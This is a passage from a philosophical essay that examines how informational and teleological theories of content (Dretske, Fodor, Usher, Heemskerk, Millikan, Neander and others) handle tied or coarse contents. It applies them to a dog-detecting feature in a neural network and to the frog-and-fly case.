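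If we distinguish contents as finely as sentences, the definition never assigns any content. Take any content p and add something that must be true, such as "and it is either raining or not raining". The longer content is true in exactly the same circumstances as p, so each is nested in the other, and clause (b) excludes both. To avoid this, Dretske has to treat logically equivalent descriptions as one piece of information. This seems reasonable for a theory based on probabilities, since logically equivalent descriptions have the same probability whatever the signal. If he also treats descriptions that are equivalent in meaning as one content, the tie between "square" and "equilateral rectangle" disappears. But then it is hard to see why he should not do the same for contents that always go together by natural law.

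### A definition that tolerates ties

Chater proposes to count each of the tied contents as a semantic content. He compares this to choosing the biggest number in the set 3, 7 and 7. No number is greater than all the others, but both sevens qualify if the biggest number only has to be at least as great as the others. Similarly, he suggests that p is a semantic content of a signal if the signal carries p and everything else it carries is nested in p.

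As Chater notes, this is Dretske's definition of digital form without the restriction to information about the same object. So Dretske's book already contained a definition that lets tied contents qualify together. He does not seem to have intended this, because he then writes that the most specific piece of information about an object is "the only piece" that a signal carries about it in digital form.

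A slightly weaker condition is also possible. On this version, p is a semantic content of a signal S if and only if

(a) S carries p, and

(b) every content that S carries and in which p is nested is also nested in p.

In other words, nothing that S carries beats p. If contents can always be combined, this gives the same results as Chater's condition. Suppose that p meets the weaker condition and that S also carries q. Then S carries "p and q", in which p is nested, so "p and q" must be nested in p, and hence q is too. With a fixed list of labels, the two conditions can give different results:

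| What the signal carries | Dretske's strict definition | Everything it carries is nested in p | Nothing it carries beats p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal, dog | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Dog and snout, which always go together | None | Both | Both |
| Mammal and outdoors, with no combined label | Both | None | Both |

In the last row, even the strict definition allows two contents, because it excludes only contents that are nested in others, and neither of these is. The weaker condition seems the best of the three for lists of labels, since it never leaves a feature without a content merely because a label is missing from the list. But when it selects "mammal" and "outdoors", the sensible response is to add "mammal outdoors" to the list, not to conclude that the feature has two contents.

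### Several contents or one coarse content?

Letting tied contents count avoids the odd conclusion that the shout about the cards has no content, but it is less clear that the shout then has two. As Chater observes, contents that track each other share all their informational properties. Any signal that carries one carries the other, and whatever is nested in one is nested in the other, so a theory that uses only information cannot distinguish them. We could equally say that the shout has one content, coarser than our words for it, which "left card up" and "right card up" both describe.

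Eric Thomson suggests something similar about perception in the comments on Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about theories of mental content. If you wouldn't notice someone replacing your perception of a rabbit with a perception of rabbit parts still joined together, Thomson says, the difference may not matter to what you perceive, and the content may be the whole group of equivalent descriptions. He thinks the problem of choosing among them arises only with concepts.

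One way to decide whether a feature has two contents or one is to ask whether the contents could ever differ in truth value. Contents tied by meaning cannot, and contents tied by natural law cannot as long as the laws hold. A feature with both "square" and "equilateral rectangle" as its contents could never be right about one and wrong about the other, so we would count the same activations as errors if we said it had one coarse content instead.

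Cohen, however, requires a theory of content to distinguish even contents that are necessarily equivalent, a requirement that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who does not know that the Morning Star is the Evening Star can rationally believe that the Morning Star is wet and the Evening Star is not. This is a good reason to distinguish the contents of beliefs. But a single feature has only a level of activation, and nothing about that level would amount to accepting "square" while rejecting "equilateral rectangle", so the coarse reading loses little for features.

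A single coarse content works less well for ties that depend on a particular collection or camera. Among the original 100 images, "dog", "snout", "dog or snout" and "dog with its snout showing" are true of the same ten, so the coarse content would include all four. Suppose the feature now fires on the wolf. "Snout" and "dog or snout" are true of the wolf, while the other two are false, so the coarse content doesn't determine whether the feature has made a mistake. If the feature has several contents instead, there is at least a definite answer for each.

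A similar-looking kind of coarse content does not involve a tie. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ, which nobody can tell from water without a laboratory. Most philosophers think that a person on Earth has thoughts about H₂O and that her double on Twin Earth has thoughts about XYZ. *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy* (Aydede, 1997) argues that a theory like Fodor's, on which the content of a thought depends on what would cause it, implies that both think about "H₂O or XYZ". Fodor replied that XYZ is impossible by natural law. Aydede therefore assumes that XYZ is possible and moves the example to two communities that live in separate parts of one forest before modern chemistry, each with a different one of the two liquids. He suggests that we should perhaps welcome the disjunctive content,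 though most philosophers take it to refute any theory that implies it.

In Aydede's example, the two liquids are alternatives. The thought guarantees neither that H₂O is present nor that XYZ is, so the disjunction "H₂O or XYZ" is the most specific thing it can guarantee. The thought is like the feature that fires both on the dog from behind and on the wolf. In a true tie, the two contents are always present together, and their disjunction is no less specific than either of them.

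Whether we should accept coarse contents depends partly on what we think a theory of content should do. Fodor wrote in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that, according to informational semantics, a creature that necessarily cannot distinguish Xs from Ys cannot have a concept that applies only to Xs. *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2010) agrees that Dretske's original definition has this implication. It calls the implication verificationist because it limits what a concept can be about to what its owner could tell apart. Those who find this implausible need something other than information to separate tied contents, and Dretske and Fodor each proposed a way to do so.

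### Dretske on the structure of complex concepts

In chapter 9 of *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske appeals to how concepts are built. A concept of H₂O is complex because it contains concepts of hydrogen and oxygen, and nobody can have it without them. A concept of water may be simple, so a child can have it without having the concept of H₂O, even if the two concepts carry exactly the same information. Similarly, someone could recognize squares without having a separate concept of equal sides, which the concept of an equilateral rectangle requires.

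This explains how two people can differ in what they think even though their thoughts carry the same information. It cannot separate two simple concepts, since neither has parts. It also may not separate contents at all, because "water" and "H₂O" could be two vehicles with the same content, with only "H₂O" made of parts, and the contents would then be as coarse as before.

A single feature in a network appears to be simple in Dretske's sense, because it supplies only one number. Aydede and Güzeldere describe a similar case, a buzzer that sounds only when a camera detects a scene exactly like the one in a stored picture. The buzz carries all the information that the picture does, but a further system can extract the details only from the picture, because the buzz is too simple. They think primitive concepts are like the buzz. Similarly, when a later part of a network receives only the value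 of a "square" feature, that value may guarantee that there are four sides, but no part of it stands for the number of sides.

A network might compute a feature for squares in different ways. One unit might combine a feature for rectangles with a feature for equal sides, while another combines a feature for rhombuses with a feature for right angles. We might naturally label the first "equilateral rectangle" and the second "right-angled rhombus", but these labels describe structure in how the network computes each unit's activity. The concept of hydrogen is part of the concept of H₂O, whereas the earlier features are causes of the unit's activity, not parts of it. If the two units have the same values for every image, no later part of the network that receives only those values can respond to the difference. Dretske's proposal applies better where a network represents something by several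 features at once, but the structure then belongs to the whole combination.

### Fodor's appeal to inference

Fodor had already proposed a way to choose one content from the many things that a mental symbol carries information about. Cohen explains it with a symbol for aardvarks that an armadillo sometimes triggers on a dark night. Armadillos trigger the symbol only because aardvarks do, but aardvarks would still trigger it if armadillos no longer did. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and he takes the content to be the property whose link to the symbol the other links depend on.

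The proposal fails when two properties necessarily occur together. For example, an aardvark is present exactly when an undetached aardvark part, meaning a part still attached to the animal, is present. This example adapts one that W. V. O. Quine used in an argument about translation. The symbol cannot be linked to one property without being linked to the other, so neither link can depend asymmetrically on the other. Cohen concludes that the theory must give the symbol either both contents or the single content "aardvark or undetached aardvark part".

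Gary Gates pressed this problem in his doctoral dissertation. According to Daniel Weiskopf, a former student of Gates who commented on Gualtiero's post, Fodor replied to the dissertation in the third chapter of *The Elm and the Expert*. His reply is that we should consider the inferences a thinker makes, and in particular which predicates she treats as compatible. Brook and Stainton (1996), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe the general aim of *The Elm and the Expert* as reconciling informational theories of content with the view that thinking is computation.

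A drawing of a house, with a triangle on top of a square, shows how this could help. The bottom edge of the triangle is also the top edge of the square. Suppose a thinker has two symbols, T and S, which respond to triangles and squares. If they stand for whole figures, nothing can be both T and S, but if they stand for undetached parts of those figures, the shared edge is both. So if the thinker always refuses to conclude that anything is both T and S, we have some reason to think her symbols stand for whole figures. We could not have learned this from the information carried by T alone, which is the same in either case.

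But the test doesn't exclude every alternative. T might stand for momentary stages of triangles, and S for momentary stages of squares. Since no stage of a triangle is a stage of a square, the thinker would again refuse to combine T and S. Cohen mentions a paper in which Greg Ray gives several examples and claims that Fodor's solution does not apply to them.

Gates (1996) argues more generally, in *The price of information*, that no theory of this kind can solve the problem, and that each repair takes the theories further from their goal of explaining content in naturalistic terms. This could happen with the house, because Fodor's test assumes that the thinker's word for "and" applies two predicates to the same thing. Suppose instead that "T and S" means "part of something that is both a triangle and a square". Nothing is both a triangle and a square, so she would refuse the combination even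 if T and S stood for parts. To rule out this reading, it seems we must already know what her "and" means.

Fodor could answer that a word means "and" only if it permits certain inferences, such as the one from "x is T" and "x is S" to "x is T and S". The alternative reading does not permit this inference, because the shared edge is part of a triangle and part of a square but not part of anything that is both. This answer is reasonable, but it helps only if we know when the thinker is applying T and S to the edge. When both symbols become active as she looks at the drawing, she may be applying them to the edge or to the whole figures, and we were trying to find out which. Weiskopf thinks Gates has a good case against Fodor's solution and most of its plausible variants. The test may still narrow down the candidates, even if it never reduces them to one without assumptions about what other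 symbols mean.

Fodor's test is difficult to apply to a single feature, because a feature makes no inferences by itself. A network may contain a later unit that is active only when a triangle feature and a square feature are both active. But that unit will respond to any picture that contains a triangle and a square, whether the two features stand for whole figures or for parts. The test also requires the network to have some way to indicate that two features concern the same object.

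In the discussion of Gualtiero's post, Thomson suggests that biological visual systems may have something like this, with nodes that each track one object. In a film of a rabbit splitting into two parts, one node would be active while the rabbit was whole and two once the parts had separated. If an artificial network had similar nodes, researchers could check whether it ever assigned its triangle and square features to the same object. The content they found would then depend on the tracking nodes and the other features as well. But the test could never distinguish "square" from "equilateral rectangle", because the two apply to exactly the same objects and are compatible with the same predicates.

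## Does the best statistical fit pick out one content?

Dretske requires a probability of 1, so firing on a single wolf stops the ten-image feature from carrying the information that a dog is present. Several later informational theories drop this requirement. On these theories, a state represents whichever candidate it depends on most strongly, even if the dependence is imperfect. This allows some errors, since the state can sometimes occur without the thing it represents. For a feature in a network, however, exact ties between candidates are hard to avoid, even though two scores for dependence that can take any value should seldom be equal. The candidate with the highest score is also often not one that anybody would want as the content.

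### Comparing probabilities

Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist, proposed in 2000 that a neural response represents the set of causes on which it statistically depends most under all stimulus conditions. Two events are statistically dependent if one occurring changes the probability of the other. Eliasmith considers both the probability of the response given each stimulus, which an experimenter learns by presenting stimuli, and the probability of each stimulus given the response, which an animal needs to know because it has only the response.

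Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and categories*, adds that neurons represent a stimulus only if the rest of the system can decode information about it from their firing. The system can usually decode many quantities from the same firing, and he takes the neurons to represent the one from which all the others follow. Two quantities tie if each follows from the other. His example is an object's position, x, and the square of that position, x². (Squaring loses the sign, so these tie only if x is never negative, but x and x³ always tie.) He chooses position because it is a standard quantity in the sciences and position squared is not. So Eliasmith does not expect statistics to break every tie. Choosing the standard quantity does not help with "dog" and "snout", because both are ordinary categories.

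Marius Usher stated a similar theory more exactly in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, summarize it in two conditions. A state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if, for every other candidate Sⱼ and every other state Rⱼ,

(1) P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ), and

(2) P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

The first condition requires Sᵢ to be more likely than anything else to produce Rᵢ. The second requires Sᵢ to be more probable given Rᵢ than given any other state. Suppose an animal has one state for mammals and another for dogs, and dogs happen to trigger the mammal state more reliably than other mammals do. The mammal state then meets the first condition for dogs but fails the second, because a dog is more likely to be present when the dog state is active than when the mammal state is.

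Rosa Cao, in a comment on Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, objects that Usher meant the two conditions as separate definitions of two kinds of content. Neither definition gives the ten-image feature a single content. The feature is certain to fire given a dog, a snout or a poodle, so no candidate is strictly best, as the first condition requires. The second condition involves no comparison between contents, so on its own it can give one feature several. For example, if no other feature were as good a sign of dogs, snouts or mammals, all three would qualify.

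Artiga and Sebastián raise four objections to theories of this kind. They argue that the theories leave too little room for error, favour causes close to the representing state over objects in the world, and do not allow one state to have several contents or several states to share the same content. They also argue that the theories do not explain what makes something a representation, since almost everything carries information about its causes. This last objection seems correct, but a theory could still identify the contents of states that we already have reason to call representations.

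### Heemskerk's theory

Usher's first condition uses the information one event carries about another, log₂ of P(R | S) / P(R). Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, instead uses mutual information, which averages over all cases, including those where the state does not occur. According to his theory, maxMI, a state's content is whichever item in a certain set of candidates shares the most mutual information with it. He presents maxMI as the theory neuroscientists implicitly use, in answer to Frances Egan's argument that content has no essential role in their explanations.

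Heemskerk places three restrictions on what we may compare. Inside the system, we may count only differences that later parts can use. If the next neuron responds only to every second spike, we should ignore the others. Outside the system, we may count only differences that the senses can detect. Finally, the candidates must be things that could help to explain a capacity, such as recognizing faces, to which the relevant part of the system contributes. Without this last restriction, there would be infinitely many candidates. The restriction uses Robert Cummins's notion of function, on which a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the whole, whatever the part's history.

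If several items share the highest score, Heemskerk includes all of them in the state's "content profile", a term he takes from Bergman. His theory therefore allows ties, which answers part of Artiga and Sebastián's objection about states with several contents.

His main evidence is that common methods in neuroscience look for whatever shares the most mutual information with a neuron's response. In one, researchers show an animal many images of random noise and average those that made a neuron fire. If the stimuli follow a normal distribution, under fairly mild assumptions this average picks out the stimulus feature that shares the most mutual information with the neuron's response. Another method searches for the stimulus features that share the most mutual information with the response. These methods are good evidence that mutual information helps researchers find what a neuron responds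 to. They are weaker evidence that researchers take it to define content, because a researcher can use a measure to find something without thinking that the measure defines it.

### The scores for the ten-image feature

The mutual information between a feature F and a candidate X is H(F) − H(F | X). The feature fires on ten of the 100 images, so H(F) is 0.469 bits. It fires on nine of the ten images that show a leash, which also leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and on one of the 90 that do not, which leaves 0.088 bits. The weighted average of these two, H(F | X), is 0.126 bits, so the mutual information between the feature and "leash" is 0.343 bits.

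| Candidate | Chance that the feature fires, given the candidate | Information from a single case, in bits | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 3.32 | 0.469 |
| Canine snout | 1 | 3.32 | 0.469 |
| Leash | 0.9 | 3.17 | 0.343 |
| Mammal | 0.5 | 2.32 | 0.269 |
| Poodle | 1 | 3.32 | 0.145 |
| Breed (poodle, other dog or no dog) | Varies | Varies | 0.469 |
| Which of the 100 images it is | Varies | Varies | 0.469 |

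The average is an improvement because it separates "poodle" from "dog". The two do equally well in a single case, since the feature fires on every poodle, but the average also counts the six other dogs on which the feature fires. "Dog" and "snout" still tie, as they must on any measure that depends only on which images have the property.

The last two rows are more surprising. The breed of dog scores as high as "dog" does, although the feature responds to all breeds alike. So does the identity of the image. The reason is that no candidate can share more information with the feature than the feature's own entropy, which is 0.469 bits, and any candidate that settles whether the feature fires reaches this maximum. (Heemskerk's own illustration credits an on-off neuron that is active a tenth of the time with more than 0.469 bits, so his invented figures cannot be right.)

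Unless a network has built-in randomness, the same image always produces the same activation. The identity of the image therefore reaches the maximum score whatever the feature is, and "dog" can at best tie with it. If the feature missed one of the ten dogs, "dog" would score 0.390 bits and the identity of the image 0.436. Noise in the feature would lower the maximum that candidates can reach. "Dog" would then tie with the identity of the image if the noise affected all dogs equally and all other images equally, and would score lower otherwise.

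### Why more detail never lowers the score

The chain rule for mutual information explains these results. For any two variables X and Y,

I(X, Y; F) = I(X; F) + I(Y; F | X).

The last term is the information that Y adds about the feature once we know X, and it is never negative. For example, knowing whether an image shows a mammal provides 0.269 bits. Knowing whether the mammal is a dog adds the remaining 0.2, for a total of 0.469. Knowing the breed as well leaves the total unchanged. Mutual information therefore penalizes a candidate for leaving out relevant detail but not for including irrelevant detail.

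Heemskerk suggests that if a lot of uncertainty about the outside item remains once we know the state, H(X | F), we can increase the mutual information by defining a new item about which less remains. But that does not follow, because the new item may also have less entropy to begin with. For example, there are 6.64 bits of uncertainty about which of the 100 images is on display, and 6.17 bits remain, on average, once we know whether the feature fires, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits. It is also 0.47 bits for "dog", because there are only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the image shows a dog, and none remains once we know whether the feature fires.

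We could, however, turn the idea into an additional rule and choose the candidate with the smallest sum of the two remaining uncertainties, H(F | X) and H(X | F). "Dog" then scores 0, the breed about 0.10 and the identity of the image 6.17, so the rule prefers "dog" to both of the finer candidates. If the feature misses a dog, the rule still prefers "dog", at 0.13, to the identity of the image, at 6.21. This seems a better rule for labelling features than mutual information alone, but it is not Heemskerk's theory, and "dog" and "snout" still tie at 0.

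### When errors become part of the content

Now suppose that two of the non-dog mammals are foxes and that the feature fires on both foxes and all ten dogs. Its entropy rises to 0.529 bits. "Dog or fox" matches its firing exactly and so scores 0.529, while "dog" scores only 0.391. If the content is whatever scores highest, Fodor's disjunction problem returns, because the feature then represents the presence of a dog or a fox and its firing on the foxes is not an error.

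Sometimes the result is reasonable. Dogs and foxes are both canids, members of the dog family, so a researcher who had labelled the feature "dog" might be right to change the label to "canid". But the same reasoning applies to anything that regularly triggers a feature, including things that have nothing in common with dogs.

One method Heemskerk cites would produce such contents. It tests whether a second item provides information about a neuron's response beyond what the first provides. If it does, Heemskerk says, we can combine the two into a new item and test that instead. "Fox" provides 0.138 bits beyond "dog", so by this method we would combine them.

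He leaves the disjunction problem open and asks whether a disjunction will always share more information with a state than any single item does. The answer is no. If the feature fired on two of six foxes, "dog or fox" would score 0.400, still more than "dog". But if it fired on two of ten, the score would fall to 0.335, below that of "dog". So under this theory, firing on a fox can count as an error if the feature fires on few enough of the foxes.

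That helps only if the list of candidates leaves out more specific disjunctions. "Dog, or one of those two foxes" scores 0.529 however many other foxes there are. "Dog, or fox in poor light" would score the same if those two foxes were the only ones photographed in poor light. Usher tries to exclude such candidates by allowing only objects as contents, not objects in a particular situation, such as a dog glimpsed in the dark. Robert Rupert, who defended a related theory in 1999, allows only natural kinds. Dan Ryder objects, in another comment on *Information and Metacognition*, that such restrictions are arbitrary. People have a concept of furniture, which is not a natural kind. And a theory of content should explain why we represent squares rather than squares in good light, even though the latter fits better, instead of ruling it out in advance.

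In their objection about error, Artiga and Sebastián consider a state that is triggered by mistake more often than correctly. Predators avoid the harmless dronefly because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose bees and droneflies each trigger a predator's "bee" state with probability 0.6, and there are three droneflies for every two bees. If nothing else triggers the state, droneflies cause 60 percent of its occurrences. Artiga and Sebastián say the state still represents bees, because otherwise we could not explain why the predator stays away. Under Usher's first condition, neither insect is the state's content, because both are equally likely to trigger it.

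They also complain that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal represents. This objection does not apply to Usher's first condition, which considers only how likely a bee is to trigger the state when present. If that probability were 0.7 for bees and 0.6 for droneflies, bees would still rank above droneflies even if droneflies were nine times as common and caused nearly nine in ten occurrences of the state.

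But the complaint does apply to mutual information. In the collection with ten dogs and six foxes, the feature fires on every dog and on two of the foxes, and "dog or fox" scores 0.400 while "dog" scores 0.391. If we replace 20 of the pictures without mammals with pictures of dogs, on which the feature also fires, "dog" scores 0.773 and "dog or fox" scores 0.723, although the network has not changed. For an artificial network, we could take the frequencies from the training data, from the inputs it receives in use, or from a test set. Unless there is a reason to prefer one of these, the feature may have no single best-scoring content.

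### Why nearer causes score at least as well

In a simple image classifier, a dog affects a feature only by affecting the image, and the image affects it only through the earlier layers of the network. Three variables X → Y → Z form a Markov chain if, once we know Y, X provides no further information about Z. By the data processing inequality, the middle variable then shares at least as much information with the last as the first does. We can derive this by applying the chain rule in two ways:

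I(Y; Z) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X, Y; Z) = I(X; Z) + I(Y; Z | X).

In a Markov chain X → Y → Z, I(X; Z | Y) is 0, so I(Y; Z) = I(X; Z) + I(Y; Z | X). The last term cannot be negative, so I(Y; Z) ≥ I(X; Z). If X is the presence of a dog, Y is the activations of the layer before the feature, and Z is the feature, then those activations have at least as much mutual information with the feature as the dog's presence does.

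In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, Sebastián and Artiga use this inequality against Usher. When someone sees a red object moving, separate parts of the visual system represent its colour and its motion, and a later state combines the two. Together, the two earlier states predict the later state at least as well as the object does, so by Usher's first condition the later state does not represent the object. In *Information and Metacognition* they had used only the motion state. Ryder objected that the motion state often occurs without the later one, since many moving things are not red, and they adopted his suggestion to use both earlier states.

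A simpler argument also applies to Usher's condition. The probability of the later state given a red moving object is an average of its probabilities given each intermediate state that such an object can produce. An average cannot be higher than the largest value in it, so the later state must be at least as probable given some intermediate state as it is given the object.

Cao replies that many different intermediate states can lead to the same perception of an object, for example under different lighting, so the perception may correlate more reliably with the object than with any one of those states. Sebastián and Artiga answer that the perception correlates at least as reliably with the disjunction of those states, that is, with at least one of them occurring.

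Heemskerk replies that perception is almost certainly not a Markov chain. The brain has many feedback connections, and stored information can enter at several stages, so a late stage may carry more information about a distant object than about a stage in between. For example, suppose an animal has a 50 percent chance of being a dog, and a system takes three glimpses of it. Each glimpse is independently right 90 percent of the time, and a final unit follows the majority. The final unit is right about 97 percent of the time. It shares 0.82 bits of information with the presence of a dog but only 0.56 with any one glimpse.

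But the final unit shares a full bit with the three glimpses together, since they determine its output. The dog, the set of three glimpses and the final unit do form a Markov chain. The same holds for systems with memory and feedback if we count everything the final stage receives as the middle variable, which then scores at least as high as the object. Heemskerk's reply therefore works against any single intermediate state but not against all of them combined, and his theory would need a reason to exclude the combination as a candidate.

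Eliasmith tries to rule out some candidates by requiring that the thing represented not "fall under the computational description", which excludes anything that the system's internal computations relate to the state. Sebastián and Artiga consider this requirement ad hoc. It may also be circular, because some philosophers define computations in terms of what they represent. And it means that, by definition, no state can represent another state it is computationally related to, although some theories of consciousness claim that this happens.

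The worry about circularity is less serious for an artificial network, because its connection weights specify the whole computation without any assumptions about content. But some of a network's features may be about its own intermediate processing, and Eliasmith's requirement would exclude such contents. The requirement also fails to exclude the image, which is outside the network and scores at least as high as any description of what the image shows.

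### Near-ties and small samples

Researchers estimate these scores from a limited number of inputs, so one image can make a large difference. If the snout were hidden in one of the ten dog pictures and the feature fired anyway, the score for "snout" would fall from 0.469 to 0.390. But if the snout were hidden in only 2 percent of all dog pictures, there would be an 82 percent chance that ten random ones all showed a snout, and "dog" and "snout" would then appear to tie exactly. We would need about 150 dog pictures to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden snout.

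Small samples also favour candidates with many possible values. If we sort the 100 images at random into 20 groups of five, knowing an image's group will, by chance, help us guess whether the feature fires. This grouping scores 0.149 bits on average, slightly more than "poodle", so a real but weak connection can score lower than a meaningless one.

Apart from sampling error, a theory needs a rule for whether candidates with slightly different scores both count. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate this with metamers, which are colours that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths but have the same effect on the eye. Suppose one of two metamers is very slightly more likely than the other to produce a state in the visual cortex. Usher's first condition allows the state to represent only the more likely colour, although it seems more natural to say that it represents either. Similarly, if an animal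 represents an object's path by both sight and hearing, his second condition counts only the state that makes the path more probable as representing it.

On Rupert's account, a term applies to several kinds if they trigger it at "equal or roughly equal" rates and every other kind triggers it at a substantially lower rate. Artiga and Sebastián reply that a state can have two contents even if the rates are quite different. Conversely, equal rates may result from a systematic mistake, as they do for bees and droneflies.

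"Roughly equal" and "substantial" are also hard to apply. The ten-image feature fires on 100 percent of dogs, 90 percent of leashes and 50 percent of mammals, so if we ignore Rupert's restriction to natural kinds, "leash" seems to belong with "dog". By mutual information, "leash" is 0.126 bits below "dog", "mammal" is 0.074 bits below "leash", and "poodle" is 0.124 bits below "mammal", so there is no obvious place to draw a line.

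We could instead treat two scores as equal when sampling error could explain the difference between them. This rule is clear, but it only tests whether we have enough data to separate the candidates. The margin for sampling error shrinks as we collect more images, and with enough of them only the candidate that fits very slightly better would qualify, as only one of the metamers does. A fixed margin would let both candidates qualify however much data we had, but the probabilities don't determine how wide it should be.

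## Can function or training history choose between tied contents?

A statistical score ranks all of a state's correlations, including those that make no difference to the animal or network. Teleological theories of content count only the correlations that helped the state do its job. They usually define a thing's function as the effect that explains why it still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping kept past animals with hearts alive. Similarly, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or what had to be present for other parts of the system to use it successfully. These theories allow for error because the state can fail at its job by occurring when that thing is absent.

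Teleological theories also specify which frequencies count. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they rely more on correlations in the environment where the animal evolved or, possibly, learned, while informational theories rely more on correlations in the current environment. For a network, the learning environment would be the training data, so a feature's content would not change whenever someone chose different test images.

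### The frog and the fly

When something small and dark moves across a frog's view, certain cells in its visual system fire and the frog darts out its tongue. Where frogs evolved, most such things were flies. But the cells also fire at a lead pellet, and the frog snaps at that too. The cells have misrepresented the pellet if they represent flies or food, but not if they represent small, dark, moving things.

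Ruth Millikan concludes that "the firing means frog food", as Martínez quotes her in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. In her theory, a signal's content depends on its consumers, the mechanisms that use it. Here, those mechanisms catch and digest the prey. She reasons that they did their job in the past when the thing was food, and that it made no difference to them whether it was black or specklike.

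Karen Neander thinks the cells represent something small, dark and moving, because she ties content to what an animal can discriminate. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses two of her reasons. First, when a frog snaps at a pellet, nothing is wrong with its detector, so she sees no error. Second, scientists who study how toads catch prey want to know how the toad tracks it, which depends on what its brain responds to. Shea replies that a state can fail because the environment is unhelpful, even if every part of the animal works. He adds that Neander's contents explain failure poorly. A toad that moves to a place full of dark specks that aren't flies will do badly there, although on her view it represents the specks correctly.

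Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), is mainly about learning, so a bird that has learned to catch flies is a better example than a frog. Suppose the bird gets food by pecking when a certain neural state is active, and learning therefore makes that state cause pecking. Dretske calls this recruitment. The state has the function of indicating flies if learning recruited it because it indicated flies. Shea groups Dretske with Millikan because both tie content to what explains successful behaviour, which seems to favour flies or prey over specks.

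Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, doubts that recruitment determines which content the state has. While the bird was learning, its state correlated to different degrees with "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck". All four also correlated with the reward, and Buckner argues that learning from rewards is sensitive only to such correlations. Dretske could require a perfect correlation, as he did in his account of the learning period, but real learners hardly ever have one.

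### Can selection favour one of two properties that always occur together?

A numerical example shows that the same difficulty arises for evolution. Suppose 20 small, dark, moving things pass a frog, 18 of them flies and two of them seeds in the wind, and the frog snaps at all 20. Each fly gives the frog 5 units of benefit, and each wasted snap loses it 1.

| What we take the cells to detect | Correct snaps | False alarms | Total benefit |
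|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving things | 20, worth 4.4 each on average | None | 88 |
| Flies | 18, worth 5 each | 2, costing 1 each | 88 |

The totals are equal because both rows describe the same 20 snaps. Martínez uses algebra to derive the same equality for an imaginary creature that eats round orange things, most of which are peaches.

Selection could still favour one property over the other if frogs differed. A frog that ignored the seeds would gain 90 units instead of 88. If its descendants had replaced the other frogs, we could say selection had favoured detecting flies over detecting dark specks in general. But if all 20 things had been flies, no frog could have gained by distinguishing flies from other specks. So selection seems unable to favour one of two properties that always occurred together.

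The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy in which balls fall through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Sober calls this selection *for* smallness and selection *of* green balls. This distinction holds even if no other balls are green. Similarly, the fly's nutrients fed the frog and its colour did not. The objection is therefore too strong as it stands, because two properties can always occur together and still have different effects.

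But darkness helped too, since the frog would not have snapped at something its cells did not respond to. Darkness explains why the cells fired, and nutrition explains why their firing was useful. We can therefore distinguish the causal roles of the two properties and still not know which one is the content. Neander's answer follows if content should explain what the animal responds to, and Millikan's follows if it should explain why responding helped.

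### How far up or down should we go?

Both answers can lead to contents their defenders don't want. The frog's ancestors also needed food that wasn't poisonous and no predators nearby, so on Millikan's view these conditions could become part of the content. Neander raised this problem with male hoverflies, which have a detector for passing females. Mating succeeds only if the female is fertile, so the same reasoning may imply that the detector represents fertile females.

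Millikan replies that the detector carries no information about fertility. Suppose 100 things fly past a male hoverfly, and 20 of them are hoverflies. Ten of those are female, nine of the females are fertile, and the detector fires for exactly the ten females. If a hoverfly is passing, firing raises the probability that it is female from 0.5 to 1. If a female is passing, the probability that she is fertile is 0.9 whether or not we know the detector fired. Martínez answers that, if a hoverfly is passing, firing also raises the probability that it is a *fertile* female, from 0.45 to 0.9. He sees no principled reason to prefer Millikan's comparison.

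Perhaps fertility can be excluded because, once we know that a female is passing, we learn nothing more about fertility from the firing. But the detector responds to shadows of a certain shape and speed on the male's retina, and once we know that such a shadow is there, we learn nothing more about sex from the firing either. If we apply the test consistently, it excludes "female" as well, and we are left with Neander's kind of content or the shadow itself. Neander has the opposite problem of excluding the shadow, and Shea notes that Neander needs a special principle to do so.

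Artiga separates two difficulties. The first is choosing between steps along the causal path, such as the fly and the pattern of light on the retina. The second is choosing between properties of a single thing, such as being small and being nutritious. He thinks Millikan solves the first, because the pattern of light isn't part of the explanation of how the frog caught and digested its prey. But he doesn't think she solves the second, because many properties of the prey are part of that explanation.

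### Asking why the properties occur together

Martínez suggests asking what keeps the properties together instead of trying to choose among them. For flies, the mechanism is reproduction, since their offspring are also small, dark and nutritious. Some philosophers of science use the term "homeostatic property cluster" for properties held together by a mechanism in this way, and think that many natural kinds are such clusters. Martínez identifies the detector's content with the smallest cluster that includes all the properties that helped the detector spread. Without "smallest", the content might grow to include the whole ecosystem. For the frog, the content is fly, a compromise between dark specks and food.

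Artiga objects that patterns of light on the retina also regularly accompany flies, so the cluster may include those patterns. He also doubts that every property an animal can represent is a cluster; red, for example, may not be. His own theory starts from the properties that explain how the consumers succeeded, and takes the content to be the property that best explains why the others occur with it. Suppose dragonflies ate only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, but being small does not explain why it is nutritious, so the content is mosquito. Similarly, honeybees collect water to cool their nests, and the fact that it is H₂O explains why it is liquid and why it evaporates.

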